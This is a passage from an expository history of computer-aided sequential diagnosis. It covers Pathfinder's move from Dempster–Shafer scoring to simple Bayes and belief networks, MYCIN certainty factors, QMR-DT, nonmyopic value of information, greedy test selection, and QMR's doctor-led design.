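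| Monocytoid cells | Effect on florid follicular hyperplasia, relative to early AIDS |
|---|---|
| Absent | Slightly more probable |
| Present or prominent | Much less probable |
| Confluent (merging into sheets) | No change |

The chart also showed that the cost of looking for the cells was negligible. A pathologist could see at a glance that the finding might distinguish the two diseases and that seeing the cells would be the strongest evidence.

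This explanation was much easier to follow than the calculation behind the recommendation. The calculation covered all the remaining diseases, the harm from each possible mistake and the chance of each answer. The chart left out almost all of that, and the rest resembled the reasoning in Internist-1's discriminating mode.

The chart's most important omission was the chance of each answer. Suppose that monocytoid cells appeared in 30% of patients with early AIDS and 1% of those with florid follicular hyperplasia. Seeing them would multiply the odds of early AIDS by 30, while not seeing them would reduce the odds by less than a third. The chart would have one long bar and one short bar, much like the real one. But if the two diseases were equally likely, the pathologist would see the cells in only about 16% of patients. The program took this into account when it ranked the finding, but a pathologist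 who looked only at the chart could easily overestimate how useful the question was.

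## Did replacing scores with probabilities improve diagnosis?

Pathfinder's builders ran three scoring methods on one specialist's estimates, and he rated the simple Bayes model above both alternatives. A later version that recorded how findings depend on one another did better still. But when Stanford researchers rebuilt Internist-1's successor around probabilities, the new version diagnosed about as well as the original.

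### From Internist-1's ratings to Bayes' rule

At first, the Pathfinder group expected the simple Bayes model to do badly, because many findings in a lymph node are related. Heckerman and colleagues recall considering fuzzy decision theory, a mathematical method for reasoning with vague words such as "rare" and "prominent". They rejected it because pathologists did not agree on what such words meant.

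Bharat Nathwani had by then given an evoking strength and a frequency, each between 0 and 1, for every pairing of a disease and a finding, because the group planned to copy Internist-1's scoring. Some members wanted to combine the evoking strengths using the Dempster–Shafer theory of belief, in which evidence can support a set of diseases without favouring any one of them. The group adopted a much simplified version that scored each disease separately. If findings support a disease with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, the belief in that disease is

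1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

For two findings, this gives the same result as MYCIN's formula for two supporting rules.

The method ignored the frequencies, although Nathwani kept insisting that they were more reliable than his evoking strengths. The group came to see a frequency as the probability of the finding given the disease, and an evoking strength as roughly the probability of the disease given the finding. They therefore discarded his evoking strengths and used Bayes' rule to calculate new ones from the frequencies. The program now applied Bayes' rule to each finding separately, but still combined the results with the Dempster–Shafer formula.

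In the earlier clinic example, disease A has a prior probability of 0.8 and disease B has 0.2, and the patient has a rash and a fever. The rash alone gives B a probability of 0.69, and the fever alone gives it 0.33. The formula combines these into a belief of 0.79 in B and 0.77 in A, or 51% and 49% after scaling to add up to 1. The simple Bayes model gives B 82%. The formula does worse because each finding's strength already includes the prior probabilities, so combining the strengths counts the priors more than once.

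The formula also cannot count evidence against a disease. Suppose the patient has a third finding that never occurs in B. Bayes' rule eliminates B, but the formula leaves B's belief at 0.79, which is still 44% after scaling.

Once the group saw that Nathwani's estimates were probabilities, they could try the simple Bayes model without asking him for anything more. They switched the program to this model without telling him. He had been satisfied with the old version, but after a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

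### Three methods on the same cases

Heckerman (1988) followed this up with a formal test in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*. All three methods used the same probabilities from Nathwani. The third, odds–likelihood updating, represented MYCIN's certainty factors. It compares each disease with all the others combined, multiplies the disease's odds by a factor for each finding, and scales the results so they add up to 1.

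Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, with no diagnosis appearing twice. A pathology resident examined the slides and entered every striking finding, without seeing which findings Pathfinder would have recommended. The study therefore compares how well the methods interpret findings, not how well they choose which findings to ask about.

Nathwani read each list of findings and wrote down his own probabilities for the diseases. He then saw the three methods' probabilities in random order, rated how well each set matched his beliefs, and could revise his own probabilities. Heckerman also used Nathwani's final probabilities and utilities to calculate how much a patient would lose, in micromorts, if the pathologist accepted each method's top diagnosis instead of the best one.

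| | Simple Bayes | Odds–likelihood | Simplified Dempster–Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 10 | 8.52 | 7.33 | 0.03 |
| Cases with the best diagnosis | 17 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Average loss in micromorts | 831 | 831 | 10,587 |

The averages give more weight to more common diseases. On average, using the Dempster–Shafer method instead of the simple Bayes model was as bad for the patient as an extra 1-in-100 chance of death.

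A method could choose the best diagnosis in half the cases and still get a rating of almost zero because Nathwani was rating the whole set of probabilities. A method that never lowers a disease's score probably spreads probability over dozens of diseases, even when it ranks the right one first. This may also explain why he had been content with the program earlier, when he had nothing to compare it with.

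The evidence that simple Bayes is better than odds–likelihood updating is weaker, because the losses were identical and the ratings differed only at a significance level of 0.07. Heckerman found that the odds–likelihood answers were nearly always less decisive. For example, suppose three diseases are equally likely, and the patient has ten findings, each of which occurs in 80% of patients with the first disease, 60% with the second and 20% with the third. Simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 95%, while odds–likelihood updating gives it 57%. With more findings of this kind, the odds–likelihood figure falls towards 50%.

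Nathwani preferred the less decisive answer in five cases. Heckerman thinks related findings had made simple Bayes too confident in these cases, and that the other method's error happened to offset this. The difference rarely mattered for the diagnosis. In 20 of the 24 cases, 95% of the probability went to diseases with the same treatment and outlook.

Heckerman left out two of the original 26 cases because Nathwani found their lists of findings confusing. In both cases, simple Bayes and odds–likelihood updating had ruled out every disease. Omitting them favours those two methods over the Dempster–Shafer method, which cannot rule anything out. A program in everyday use would have to cope with such patients.

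The study covers one specialist and one field, and Heckerman warns against extending its results to other specialists or fields. It is also weak evidence about Dempster–Shafer theory in general, because he describes this version as the work of novices. But the results contradict a claim he had heard at several workshops, that the choice of method makes little difference in a large system.

### The assumption inside certainty factors

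MYCIN's designers had hoped to avoid the assumptions of the simple Bayes model. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), Heckerman showed that certainty factors require stronger assumptions.

The designers originally defined a positive certainty factor as the share of the remaining doubt that a piece of evidence removes. A factor of 0.7 raises a probability of 0.4 to 0.82, which is 70% of the way to 1. A negative factor removes a share of the probability, so −0.5 halves it. The designers also required that the order of the evidence not matter, but under their definition it does. Starting from 0.4, applying 0.7 and then −0.5 gives 0.41, while the opposite order gives 0.76.

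Heckerman dropped the original definition of the certainty factor but kept the requirements it had to meet. He showed that any certainty factor meeting them must depend on the likelihood ratio λ, which is the probability of the finding in patients with the disease divided by its probability in patients without it. When λ is above 1, setting the certainty factor to 1 − 1/λ reproduces MYCIN's formula for combining factors exactly. For instance, factors of 0.7 and 0.3 correspond to ratios of 3.33 and 1.43. Multiplying the ratios gives 4.76, which converts back to a factor of 0.79, the same result as in MYCIN.

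But multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are independent both among patients with the disease and among patients without it. The simple Bayes model requires independence only within each disease. The extra requirement usually fails when there are more than two diseases, because the patients without a given disease have different diseases. Suppose half the patients without disease C have A and half have B. Rash and fever each occur in 90% of patients with A and 10% of those with B, independently within each disease. Among patients without C, 50% have a rash and 50% have a fever, so 25% would have both if the findings were independent, but 41% do.

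Certainty factors also assume that a rule supports its conclusion equally strongly whatever other evidence the program has. Heckerman and colleagues give the example of a rule that peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, suggests appendicitis. If the patient has vaginal bleeding, a ruptured ectopic pregnancy becomes more likely, and because it can cause peritonitis, peritonitis does too. Appendicitis becomes less likely, because the pregnancy would explain the peritonitis. But the rule would wrongly make appendicitis more likely, because peritonitis is more likely.

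The match with probability was only partial, since Heckerman found that MYCIN's formula for chaining one rule to another has no exact probabilistic interpretation. But its method of combining findings that bear on the same disease still relied on the independence assumption, which the designers had left implicit.

### Comparing diseases two at a time

Simple Bayes had done better than its rivals, but it wrongly assumed that lymph node findings are independent of one another within each disease. In some diseases, for example, a node with abundant follicles is much more likely to have damaged sinuses (the channels that lymph flows through). The builders had merged a few closely related findings, such as the extent and distribution of dead tissue, but many dependencies remained.

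A belief network is a compromise between the two choices that critics in the 1970s had seen, which were to treat all findings as independent or to estimate a probability for every combination of them. It is a diagram with a node for the disease, a node for each finding, and arrows that show which nodes depend directly on which others. The expert estimates a finding's probabilities only for the possible combinations of values of the nodes that point to it. Heckerman and colleagues reasoned that specialists cannot keep track of every dependency, so a program could match them by recording only the dependencies they recognize.

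In 1986, Heckerman and Nathwani tried to draw such a network for the whole of lymph node disease and failed. Nathwani often couldn't say whether two findings were related. According to Heckerman, he would sometimes reply, "I've never thought about these two features at the same time before." Each finding helped him tell apart the diseases in a different group, and he never confused one group with the other.

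Heckerman's answer was the similarity network. The expert links pairs of diseases that are easy to confuse, until a path of links connects every pair of diseases. For each link, the expert supposes that the patient has one of the two linked diseases and draws a small belief network of the findings that help tell them apart. Software then merges the small networks into one.

A cut-down version of Heckerman's sore throat example, with some details invented, shows how this saves work. The patient has viral pharyngitis, strep throat or mononucleosis, and there are four yes-or-no findings: abdominal pain, looking very ill, spots on the palate and an enlarged spleen. The expert links strep throat to each of the other two diseases:

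- **Viral pharyngitis or strep throat:** abdominal pain, looking very ill and palatal spots help to tell them apart. Patients with abdominal pain are more likely to look very ill, so an arrow connects those two findings.
- **Strep throat or mononucleosis:** only palatal spots and an enlarged spleen help.

The expert never has to consider whether abdominal pain and an enlarged spleen are related, because they do not appear in the same comparison. The expert leaves a finding out of a comparison only when it is equally common in both diseases, so one estimate covers both.

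Palatal spots are equally common in viral pharyngitis and mononucleosis, but this equality remains hidden because the expert never compared the two diseases. Heckerman therefore added partitions. For each finding, the expert sorts the diseases into sets before giving any numbers, and all the diseases in a set share the same probabilities.

| Model of the three diseases | Probabilities to estimate, besides the priors |
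|---|---|
| Every combination of findings | 45 |
| Simple Bayes | 12 |
| Belief network | 15 |
| Belief network, using what the comparisons left out | 11 |
| Belief network with partitions | 10 |

The final model needs fewer estimates than simple Bayes, even though it records a dependency that simple Bayes ignores. The same was true of Pathfinder, whose belief network contained 74,854 probabilities. Nathwani had to supply only 13,736 of them, compared with 16,620 for the simple Bayes version. For one finding, an unusual change in the centres of the follicles, he sorted all the diseases into five sets.

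He gave these estimates in 39 hours, including the time spent on partitions, or about one every ten seconds. The method made the task manageable, but he can't have had much time to think about each number.

Some dependencies were also approximate. The percentages of six cell types in a lymph node cannot add up to more than 100, so each limits the others. Heckerman and Nathwani treated the percentages as independent within each disease and then had the program reject impossible totals.

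Heckerman proved that merging the small networks gives a valid result, but only if no finding completely rules out a disease. Pathfinder does not meet this condition, since it can rule out every disease but one. He acknowledged that the condition made similarity networks less useful for lymph nodes and hoped that further theoretical work would relax it.

### Was the larger model worth building?

In *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, Heckerman and Nathwani (1991) compared the simple version with the belief network on 53 cases. They took the cases in sequence from those other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, and included poorly prepared slides. A community pathologist entered what she saw through the microscope. Unlike the resident in 1988, she could consult both versions' recommendations if unsure what to enter next. Nathwani then rated the probabilities from each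 version without knowing which version had produced them.

| | Simple Bayes | Belief network |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to build | 48 | 85 |
| Average rating out of 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Cases with the best diagnosis | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

The difference in ratings is unlikely to be due to chance (significance level 0.007). The difference in losses is less certain (0.08) because both versions had zero loss in most cases and the averages depend on a few mistakes with large losses.

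Heckerman and Nathwani used the losses to judge whether the extra work was worthwhile. At Nathwani's rate of $20 per micromort, the belief network was worth about $6,000 more per patient. They valued the 40 or so extra hours at $400 each, or $16,000, so the larger model would pay for itself after three patients. At the $10 per micromort Nathwani had used in the 1988 study, it would still take only about five patients.

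This calculation assumes that a pathologist would always accept the diagnosis that Pathfinder's probabilities favoured, but in practice pathologists could overrule it.

Nathwani rated the belief network more than 1.5 points higher than the simple version in 12 cases and more than 1.5 points lower in three. Recording dependencies helped in eight of the 12, but only three of these involved related findings that the pathologist had entered. In the other five, the network had helped Nathwani to give better estimates. For the simple version, he had to estimate the colour of the material inside large lymphoid cells for each disease by averaging in his head over the different kinds of cell, whereas with the network he could consider one kind at a time.

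Partitions improved the estimates in four of the 12 cases. In two cases, Nathwani knew more than when he had supplied the numbers for the simple version. He had once said that certain clusters of cells never appeared in most of the diseases, but had since seen some that did. Updating the simple version would have closed part of the gap. On the other hand, the builders had tested the simple version on more than 300 imaginary cases and the network on only about 70, so the simple version had received more correction.

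In another case, splitting a disease into two subtypes helped rule it out. One form of necrotizing lymphadenitis always shows dead tissue, and the other never shows large numbers of plasma cells. A node with many plasma cells and no dead tissue therefore fits neither form. The simple version treated the two forms as a single disease with independent findings, so it kept that disease on the list.

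Heckerman and Nathwani overstate their result when they conclude that the belief network was at least as accurate as Nathwani. He supplied the network's knowledge, the utilities and the standard for each case, so the study mostly measured how well the program reproduced his judgements. By design, his diagnoses had a loss of zero. The study found no significant difference between him and the program, but this is weak evidence that they were equally good, especially as he worked from another pathologist's list and not the slides.

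They did not use the patient's true disease as the standard because, in a separate study that did, a non-specialist's mistakes in recognizing findings were enough to hide any difference between the two versions. Better probabilities therefore improved the reasoning from a given list of findings, but would not necessarily make patients' diagnoses more accurate if the list was wrong.

Neither comparison had a group of pathologists working without the program. Grantome lists a grant for a multicentre randomized trial to test whether Pathfinder helped general pathologists both recognize findings and combine them. The record includes *Evaluation of an Expert System on Lymph Node Pathology* by Nathwani, Clarke, Lincoln and colleagues (1997) among the grant's publications, but gives no results.

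### Internist-1's ratings as probabilities

Heckerman also examined Internist-1's scoring with Randolph Miller, one of the program's designers. According to Heckerman and colleagues, the two men showed that the scores were equivalent to odds–likelihood updating, with the points acting as logarithms. For example, if 20 points multiplied the odds of a disease by 10, 40 points would multiply them by 100.

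Internist-1's arithmetic was probabilistic, although its designers had not set out to use probability. Its frequencies were rough probabilities of findings given diseases. Its import ratings also reflected probability, since they were low for findings that a trivial illness could easily cause. But its evoking strengths partly stood in for prior probabilities, so adding several of them could count a common disease's higher prior probability more than once, as Pathfinder's Dempster–Shafer formula did. The scores also did not convert into a probability for each disease, so Internist-1 could not have used them to calculate a question's value of information.

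This work led to QMR-DT, a version of Quick Medical Reference (Internist-1's successor) that its builders published in 1991. It was a belief network with diseases in one layer and findings in another. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (1990) gives its size as 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 links between them.

Unlike Pathfinder, QMR-DT allowed a patient to have any combination of diseases. An average finding had links to about ten diseases, which can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations. To avoid estimating a probability for each combination, the builders used a rule called noisy-OR, which assumes that each disease produces the finding independently of the others. If one disease causes a fever in 80% of patients and another in 50%, the chance that neither causes a fever in a patient with both is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, so the chance of a fever is 90%. The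 builders had to estimate only one number for each link, plus the chance that something outside the network causes the finding.

This answered the objection that probabilistic programs could not handle several diseases at once, but the calculations were slow. *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (Heckerman, 1989) presented an exact method called quickscore. Its running time roughly doubles with each additional finding that is present, so it is too slow for a patient with 50 findings, like the one in Internist-1's published case. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (Shwe and Cooper, 1990) studied an approximate method. It generates many random patients from the network, gives more weight to those whose diseases fit the real patient's findings, and estimates each disease's probability from its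 share of the total weight.

Heckerman had hoped that QMR-DT would significantly outperform the original. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (1996) reports that Middleton and colleagues found the two programs' diagnostic performance similar. QMR-DT used the original's disease profiles, including any gaps or mistakes, and derived its probabilities from the same coarse ratings. It also left out the links between diseases, which had let Internist-1 favour related diagnoses. The comparison therefore cannot show whether using probabilities made no difference or brought an improvement that the missing links cancelled out.

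## When does looking one question ahead fail?

Even with better probabilities, Pathfinder looked only one test ahead when valuing a question, as Gorry and Barnett's program had. This often does no harm, because the program recalculates after every answer. It does harm when no single answer is worth having but several together are, because the program then stops without asking any of those questions. Gorry had blamed some of his program's early stops on this.

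### Three weak tests

In the clinic from the earlier examples, disease A has a probability of 0.8 and B has 0.2, and any wrong diagnosis costs 100. Suppose the doctor has three tests like test U, each positive in 30% of patients with A and 60% of patients with B. Among patients with the same disease, the test results are independent. Each test costs 0.5.

As before, a single test has no value. Two positive results raise the probability of B to exactly 0.5, so the doctor loses nothing by sticking with A, and a pair of tests has no value either. Three raise it to 0.67. For 10,000 patients, the results are:

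| Positive results | Patients with A | Patients with B | Best diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,744 | 128 | A |
| 1 | 3,528 | 576 | A |
| 2 | 1,512 | 864 | A |
| 3 | 216 | 432 | B |

Without tests, the doctor diagnoses A in everyone and is wrong about 2,000 patients. With all three results, the doctor is wrong about 1,784. The expected loss falls by 2.16 per patient, which is more than the 1.50 that the tests cost. Running the tests one at a time and stopping at the first negative result is better still, because the average patient has only 1.5 tests, at a cost of 0.75.

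A one-step program calculates that the first test has a value of zero and a cost of 0.5, so it diagnoses A at once. A program that looks two tests ahead does the same. But if two of the tests were run anyway and both were positive, the one-step program would calculate a value of 15 for the third.

### Two tests that only help together

Suppose two tests always agree in patients with A (both positive or both negative, equally often) and always disagree in patients with B. Each test is positive in half the patients with either disease, so one result leaves the probability of B at 0.2. Both results together identify the disease and remove the expected loss of 20. Levels of thyroid hormone and the pituitary hormone that controls it behave a little like this. They usually move in opposite directions when the disease is in the thyroid, and in the same direction when it is in the pituitary.

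Choosing by entropy would have worked for the three weak tests, because each of them lowers the average entropy slightly. It does not help here, because one result alone gives no information about the disease. Even with both results, the simple Bayes model would leave the probability of B at 0.2, because it records only that each test is positive half the time in each disease. Looking further ahead helps only if the model also records how the two findings depend on each other, as a belief network can.

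A question can also be valuable only because it shows which test to run next. In *AFABench*, Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an artificial dataset around this idea to compare methods of "active feature acquisition", machine learning's current name for problems like sequential diagnosis. One "context" value gives no information about the answer but shows which block of measurements to look at. With three blocks, always taking the most informative next measurement requires 5.69 measurements on average to be certain of the answer. The best plan reads the context first and requires 3.25. With a single block, the context is useless, and the averages are 2.44 for taking the most informative next measurement and 2.25 for the best plan.

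### Searching further ahead

A deeper search can help, but nobody knows in advance how deep it must go. Looking two tests ahead finds the pair, and looking three ahead finds the weak tests. *Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) proves that if no set of fewer than *k* answers can shift the probabilities of the possible diagnoses, any search of fewer than *k* steps gives the tests no higher value than stopping.

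Each extra step also takes much more computation. Looking two steps ahead was already too much for Gorry's heart program, and with twenty relevant tests, a third step would add 54,720 sets of disease probabilities. Rodler, Schmid and Schekotihin (2017) point out in *A Generally Applicable, Highly Scalable Measurement Computation and Optimization Approach* that choosing the best sequence is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. They describe one-step lookahead as standard practice in diagnosing faulty devices and say its results are often reasonable and sometimes nearly optimal.

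Full searches are sometimes feasible. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich (2005), in *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies*, searched systematically for complete testing plans on five diagnostic datasets, using a bound on costs to discard large parts of the search tree. Their searches ran on ordinary desktop computers and in most cases found better plans than greedy methods, which always choose the test that looks best at the moment.

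They also found a problem that Gorry's calculations had not shown. When the probabilities come from a few hundred patients, a thorough search can find plans that rely on chance patterns in those patients' records and then do badly on new patients. They had to build safeguards against this into the search.

Even with the right probabilities, looking further ahead can occasionally give a worse result. Sengupta constructs a small problem with five yes-or-no features and four questions allowed. A program that plans two steps ahead and replans after each answer is always right, while one that plans three steps ahead is right 28 times out of 29. In Sengupta's trials, a three-step search also did worse than a two-step search when it ran out of time and fell back on the one-step choice. Falling back on the finished two-step choice instead solved this.

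### Valuing several tests at once

Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, looked for a way to notice useful groups of tests without searching every sequence. Their method has four steps:

1. Calculate each test's value minus its cost, as in one-step lookahead. If any result is positive, recommend the best test.
2. If none is, list the tests in order of this figure, starting with the highest.
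3. Calculate the value of the first two tests together, then the first three, and so on, subtracting the cost of the whole group each time.
4. If any group is worth its cost, recommend the first test on the list. Once the result is in, start again.

For the three weak tests, the net value of running one is −0.5 and of running two is −1, but the net value of running all three is 2.16 − 1.50 = 0.66. The program therefore runs the first test. If the result is negative, the other two can no longer change the diagnosis, so the program stops. If the result is positive, it continues.

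A group of 20 yes-or-no tests has over a million possible sets of results. To avoid listing them, Heckerman and his co-authors use the logarithm of each result's likelihood ratio, which they call its weight of evidence. The weights of independent tests add up, and by the central limit theorem, the sum of many weights roughly follows a bell curve. The program calculates this curve for patients with each disease and uses it to estimate how often the total would be high enough to change the decision.

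In the example, B becomes the better diagnosis when the combined likelihood ratio passes 4. The bell curve gives a value of about 2.4 for all three tests, fairly close to the true 2.16. For two tests it gives 1.25 instead of zero, but a program can list the possible results of so few tests directly.

The method can still stop too soon because it counts the cost of the whole group in advance. If each weak test cost 1 unit, the group would cost 3 and the program would diagnose A immediately. Running the tests one at a time would cost only 1.5 on average, less than the 2.16 they are worth.

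The method can also miss a pair of tests that are useful only together. Each has zero value on its own, so its cost determines its place on the list, and other tests with no value of their own may come between the two. The bell curve also assumes that findings are independent, although Heckerman and colleagues show how to merge small groups of related findings into one.

The method's most serious restriction is that it handles only two hypotheses and two decisions. To use it in Pathfinder, the team would have had to reduce 62 diseases to two categories, such as benign and malignant, losing most of the detail in Nathwani's utilities. The article reports no experiment, only the hope that someone would compare the method with one-step lookahead.

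*A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) describes a modern relative of this approach. The program picks the best set of measurements given the results so far, takes one measurement from it, and then picks a new set. In AFABench, a method of this type did better than one-step methods on the artificial data with the context value. But it never started with the context, because knowing which block to look at has little use in a plan that fixes all its measurements beforehand.

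### When the greedy choice is nearly the best

Greedy selection sometimes comes with a guarantee. The one in *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) requires that a test's expected benefit, however the program measures it, is never negative and never grows as other results come in. Informally, the tests must have no synergies.

If both conditions hold, a greedy program achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the average benefit of the best possible plan with the same number of tests. If it may run twice as many tests as the best plan, it achieves at least 86%. When the aim is instead to reach a set level of benefit at the lowest cost, the greedy program's cost is at most the minimum multiplied by a factor that grows slowly, as the square of a logarithm.

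Without the no-synergy condition, Golovin and Krause show that some problems defeat every fast method, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty.

Both failures above break the condition. The value of the third weak test rises from 0 to 15 after two positive results. In the pair of tests whose results agree or disagree, the value of the second test rises from 0 to 20 once the first result is known.

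Whether the condition holds depends on how one measures benefit, as Sengupta stresses. Golovin and Krause prove that it holds when benefit is the total probability of the hypotheses a test rules out, provided each hypothesis determines the result of every test. The pair of tests meets this requirement if one counts four hypotheses instead of two: A with both positive, A with both negative, B with only the first positive, and B with only the second positive. The first result then rules out two of the four, which together have half the total probability. A greedy program would run that test and then the other, without looking ahead.

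This remedy can go wrong if the hypotheses include irrelevant details. Suppose the doctor can also ask a question that is unrelated to either disease and has four equally likely answers. If the hypotheses include its answer, the question rules out three quarters of the probability and scores higher than either useful test. Sengupta proves that in a problem of this kind with two questions allowed, choosing by such a score can lose all of the possible gain, while the irrelevant details don't affect an exact two-step search.

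The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. Sengupta mentions a score that satisfies Golovin and Krause's condition on a problem that three tests can solve. The guarantee for that score would only limit the number of tests to about 28.

### Two mechanics and a formula

Some problems need no lookahead. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (Kalagnanam and Henrion, 1990) studies one such problem, how to find the fault in a motorcycle engine. It assumes that exactly one component is faulty, that the mechanic can tell for certain whether a component is faulty by checking it, that the cost of a check doesn't depend on the order of the checks, and that the mechanic keeps checking until the fault turns up.

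The best order then runs from the lowest to the highest ratio of a check's cost to the probability that its component is faulty. If check *j* comes just before check *k*, swapping them saves the cost of *j* whenever *k*'s component is the faulty one, and adds the cost of *k* whenever *j*'s is. The swap lowers the expected cost if *j* has the higher ratio, so an order that no swap can improve must run from the lowest ratio to the highest.

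Kalagnanam and Henrion chose five common symptoms, each with four to six possible faults, and interviewed three experienced mechanics. One refused to give any rules, saying that the right tests located the fault exactly but that he could not describe them. The other two each gave an order of checks for every symptom, along with estimates of how likely each fault was and how many minutes each check took. For an engine that idled badly because of the carburettor, one mechanic's answers were:

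| Possible fault | Minutes to check | Probability | Mechanic's order | Calculated order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle speed adjustment | 15 | 0.263 | 1 | 2 |
| Clogged speed jet | 30 | 0.105 | 2 | 3 |
| Air leak | 15 | 0.526 | 3 | 1 |
| Excess fuel from the pump | 30 | 0.105 | 4 | 4 |
| **Expected time** | | | **50 minutes** | **32 minutes** |

The mechanic left the most probable fault until third, although it was one of the quickest to check. Across all five symptoms, the calculated order cut the expected time by an average of 16.5% for one mechanic and 12% for the other, or about 14% overall. The savings ranged from nothing to about half of the expected time.

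Kalagnanam and Henrion calculated both expected times from each mechanic's own estimates, without timing any repairs. On those estimates the formula can't do worse than the mechanic, so the 14% measures how far the mechanics' habits departed from their own estimates. The two mechanics disagreed sharply about which faults were most likely, perhaps because dealers see newer motorcycles than independent garages do. A sensitivity analysis suggested that the formula would keep its advantage even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of up to about 2.5.

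The mechanics may not have been trying to save time either. Kalagnanam and Henrion suggest that such rules might have evolved to keep the customer paying for as long as seemed reasonable. When shown the new orders, both mechanics agreed that they were workable. One was surprised but accepted that they were better, while the other rejected them because he preferred to follow the chain of causes through the engine.

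A patient is much harder to diagnose than an engine. A mechanic normally ends up finding the faulty part, so nobody has to estimate the harm from each possible wrong diagnosis, and the calculation mostly counts minutes of work. Engineers also often know exactly how a device works and can check many parts with near certainty. In medicine, most tests only shift the probabilities, and the doctor has to decide when to stop testing without ever being sure.

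### How often does looking further help?

Recent comparisons find large gains on problems that researchers designed to need planning, and small ones on most real data. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, trained a method that takes account of all later measurements when choosing the next. They scored it on accuracy and cost combined, where higher is better:

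| Method | Four artificial datasets | Eight real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| New method, planning to the end | 0.894 | 0.705 |
| Two older methods that also plan to the end | 0.895 and 0.876 | 0.687 and 0.623 |
| Best one-step method | 0.664 | 0.682 |

On the real data, one of the older planning methods did worse than the best one-step method, so how well a method learns can matter more than how many questions ahead it looks. When every case had the same fixed budget, the new method's lead on real data almost disappeared (0.689 to 0.686).

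The gains on some medical data may still matter. On a mortality dataset and a breast cancer dataset, the new method started with screening measurements that predicted nothing by themselves and used them to choose laboratory or molecular tests. One-step methods overlooked these measurements and got less accuracy for their cost, but they remained fairly competitive because several other measurements were informative individually.

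Schütz and colleagues also conclude that planning helps little on many real datasets. With a fixed budget, using the same list of measurements for every patient was among the best methods on their diabetes and intensive-care data, much as in Warner's heart program.

Sengupta's comparison better isolates the effect of search depth, because the searches use the same fitted probabilities. On nine real datasets, several of them medical, searching three steps ahead scored 0.01 higher than searching two, on a scale where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. That difference was within the margin of error. But the trial allowed only three questions per case, so it could not have detected a benefit from combinations of more than three.

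*Project Hermes* (2026), which describes a health questionnaire for users of wearable devices, reports that greedy selection achieved 94% of the information gain of three-step lookahead on synthetic data. Greedy selection took one or two seconds, while three-step lookahead took more than 30.

These results are weaker evidence about Gorry's kind of program than they seem. The one-step methods in AFABench and the questionnaire choose tests by information, which gives every weak test some value. Gorry's program gave weak tests no value, which is why it stopped so early in his chondrosarcoma experiment.

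Language models that learn to ask questions show a similar pattern. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding a model for information gained over several questions helped greatly on a task designed to require planning, but only a little in the game Twenty Questions.

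## What became of the programs and of their way of asking questions?

Internist-1 led to a commercial product called Quick Medical Reference (QMR), and Pathfinder led to one called Intellipath. Octo Barnett, who had worked with Gorry on sequential diagnosis, later built a program called DXplain. Letting a program choose each test caught on less widely. In 1999, Borst observed that most diagnostic programs still took in all the findings at once. Sequential diagnosis came back in the 2020s, when researchers began to test whether language models could work through a case step by step.

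### A program that waits for the doctor's question

QMR grew out of a chore. Every month, Randolph Miller printed several hundred pages of Internist-1's disease profiles for Jack Myers to consult. When personal computers appeared, Miller wrote programs that let Myers sort the profiles on a screen, and in the mid-1980s he expanded these into QMR. Miller describes it as a toolkit that took seconds or minutes to use, compared with 60 to 90 minutes for a full Internist-1 consultation. A doctor could:

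- look up which findings best confirm a suspicion of lupus, or which diseases most resemble gout
- enter a few puzzling findings and see which disease, or set of related diseases, would explain them together
- name a diagnosis and have the program criticize it
- name a disease and see which findings would reveal its complications

QMR's tool for criticizing a diagnosis came closest to choosing questions. It listed the findings that supported the doctor's diagnosis, the expected findings that the patient lacked, and the unchecked findings worth checking next. Gorry's "ANY IDEAS" prompt had offered something similar, but the program controlled the rest of the session, whereas in QMR the doctor chose which disease to pursue. Borst adds that QMR labelled the tests it proposed with a cost class, such as "simple, inexpensive" laboratory tests, and left the doctor to decide whether a test was worth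 its cost.

Miller and Fred Masarie, who wrote much of QMR's code, argued for this approach in a 1990 article, *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*. They criticized programs that take over a whole case, as Internist-1 had. Miller later said QMR was based on the principle that clinicians, not programs, discover, describe and try to solve diagnostic problems, so an intelligent user is the most important part of the system. Such a user can also abandon an unproductive line of questioning, which Internist-1 had not allowed.

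This approach has a weakness, because a doctor who has not thought of a disease will not ask QMR to criticize it. Myers had started the project partly because busy doctors fail to think of unusual diseases. The tool that worked from findings to diseases helped with this, provided the doctor could find the right answer in its output. When Miller entered fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red cells in the blood, it ranked 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining first.

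Practising pathologists and trainees used Intellipath, which combined Pathfinder's method with a videodisc of microscope images. The images addressed non-specialists' mistakes in recognizing findings, which better probabilities could not fix. Doctors reached Barnett's DXplain over a national computer network, according to *Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications*.

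### Four programs on 105 cases

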